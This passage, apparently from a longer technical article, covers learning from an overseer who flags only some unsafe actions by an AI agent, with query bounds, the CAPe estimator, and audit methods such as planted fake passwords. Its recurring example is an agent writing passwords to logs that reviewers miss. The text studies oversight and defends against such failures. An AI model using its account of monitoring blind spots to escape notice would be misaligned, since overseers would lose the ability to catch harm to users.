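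The bound's main advantage is that it grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, so reducing the permitted error from 10% to 1% roughly doubles the number of queries. Randomly chosen actions would require about ten times as many. The main drawback is the factor 1/ω. If the overseer answers 30% of queries about unsafe actions, the agent needs 3.3 times as many queries as with an overseer who always answers them, and at 5% it needs 20 times as many. The new bound is about θ/ω times as large as a standard bound for learning from an overseer who also confirms safe actions, or nearly seven times as large when θ = 2 and ω = 0.3.

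If α is unknown, the agent needs further queries, in proportion to

θ · [d · ln(θ/α) + ln(1/δ)] / (α² · ω).

This part doesn't depend on ε, but it becomes very large when unsafe actions are rare. When α is 10%, the factor 1/α² is 100, and at 1% it is 10,000.

Violating SCAR affects the two versions differently. When α is known, the agent never discards the correct hypothesis, because it doesn't rule out any hypothesis based on silence. If overseers rarely recognize password-writing, the agent will need more queries than the bound allows and may never finish, but if it does finish, its error will still be small. When α is unknown, the agent also learns from how often it gets an answer. If few queries about disputed actions are answered, it infers that few of those actions are unsafe and discards hypotheses that mark too many of them as unsafe. But the response rate could also be low because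 overseers miss that kind of danger, and the agent might then discard the correct hypothesis.

The proof also assumes that no single action makes up a noticeable share of the data. Asking again about the same action gives the same reply, so if the agent runs one command 300 times and its query about that command fails, it can't learn more by asking about the other 299 runs. Mansouri and colleagues leave this case open, along with the case in which no hypothesis is exactly right.

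Queries can also help estimate α, although choosing which actions to query breaks SCAR. In *Class Prior Estimation in Active Positive and Unlabeled Learning* (2020), Perini, Vercruyssen and Davis present CAPe, a method that uses the developer's knowledge of the selection rule. CAPe ranks all cases by how much the learner would gain from asking about them, then estimates each case's propensity from how often it would rank near the top in random subsets of the data. It counts each labeled case as one positive and each unlabeled case as a fraction of one. The fraction comes from the formula for updating a risk after one silent review, with the classifier's risk estimate as the starting risk. The average of these counts over all cases is the estimate of α.

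CAPe was more accurate than TIcE and two kernel methods on seven of nine data sets, often with fewer than 100 labels. It was also more accurate on seven when simulated users were unsure or made mistakes. The users were labeling normal cases to help detect anomalies, so "positive" meant normal in these tests. The positive class therefore made up 64% to 99% of each data set, whereas unsafe actions are usually rare.

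The result also depends on the classifier, and Perini and colleagues blame its errors for estimates that were too high on the other two data sets. In the 10,000-action example, even with the true propensities, a classifier that gave password-writing a risk of 9% would produce an estimate of about 566 unsafe actions instead of 1,000. A developer can use the selection rule to calculate which actions an agent will ask about, but not whether the overseer will recognize the danger.

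### Dangers that no reviewer recognizes

Suppose nobody involved knows that writing passwords to logs is unsafe. The overseer flags 275 file deletions and nothing else. A random audit finds only hidden deletions and gives an estimate of 500 unsafe actions in total. Planting deletions and comparing two reviewers both give the same estimate. The true number is twice that, but a developer could easily mistake the agreement for confirmation. With the resulting α of 5%, the test of SCAR finds nothing wrong. Queries about passwords never get an answer, and the audit adds about ten actions that write passwords to logs to the confirmed-safe examples.

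To find such a danger, the developer needs evidence that doesn't depend on recognizing it in the action. Auditors can follow a random sample of actions for weeks and look for harm, such as a stranger logging in to an account whose password the agent recorded. The developer can also put a fake password in a log file and set an alarm for any attempt to use it. Outside specialists can plant dangers that the regular reviewers have never heard of, but only ones the specialists know about. Each of these methods can miss harm that comes late or that nobody traces back to the agent.

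A random audit can still become useful later if the developer keeps full records of the sample. What an audit finds depends on the rules the auditors apply. Google's *Transparency Report* estimates the share of YouTube views that go to rule-breaking videos, and warns that this share will rise if the rules expand to cover new types of content. When YouTube tightened its policy on online gambling in early 2025, the measured rate rose slightly, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. Similarly, once someone learns that passwords in logs are dangerous, auditors can re-examine the 200 stored cases. They would find about ten cases of password-writing, enough to estimate roughly 500 in the whole log.
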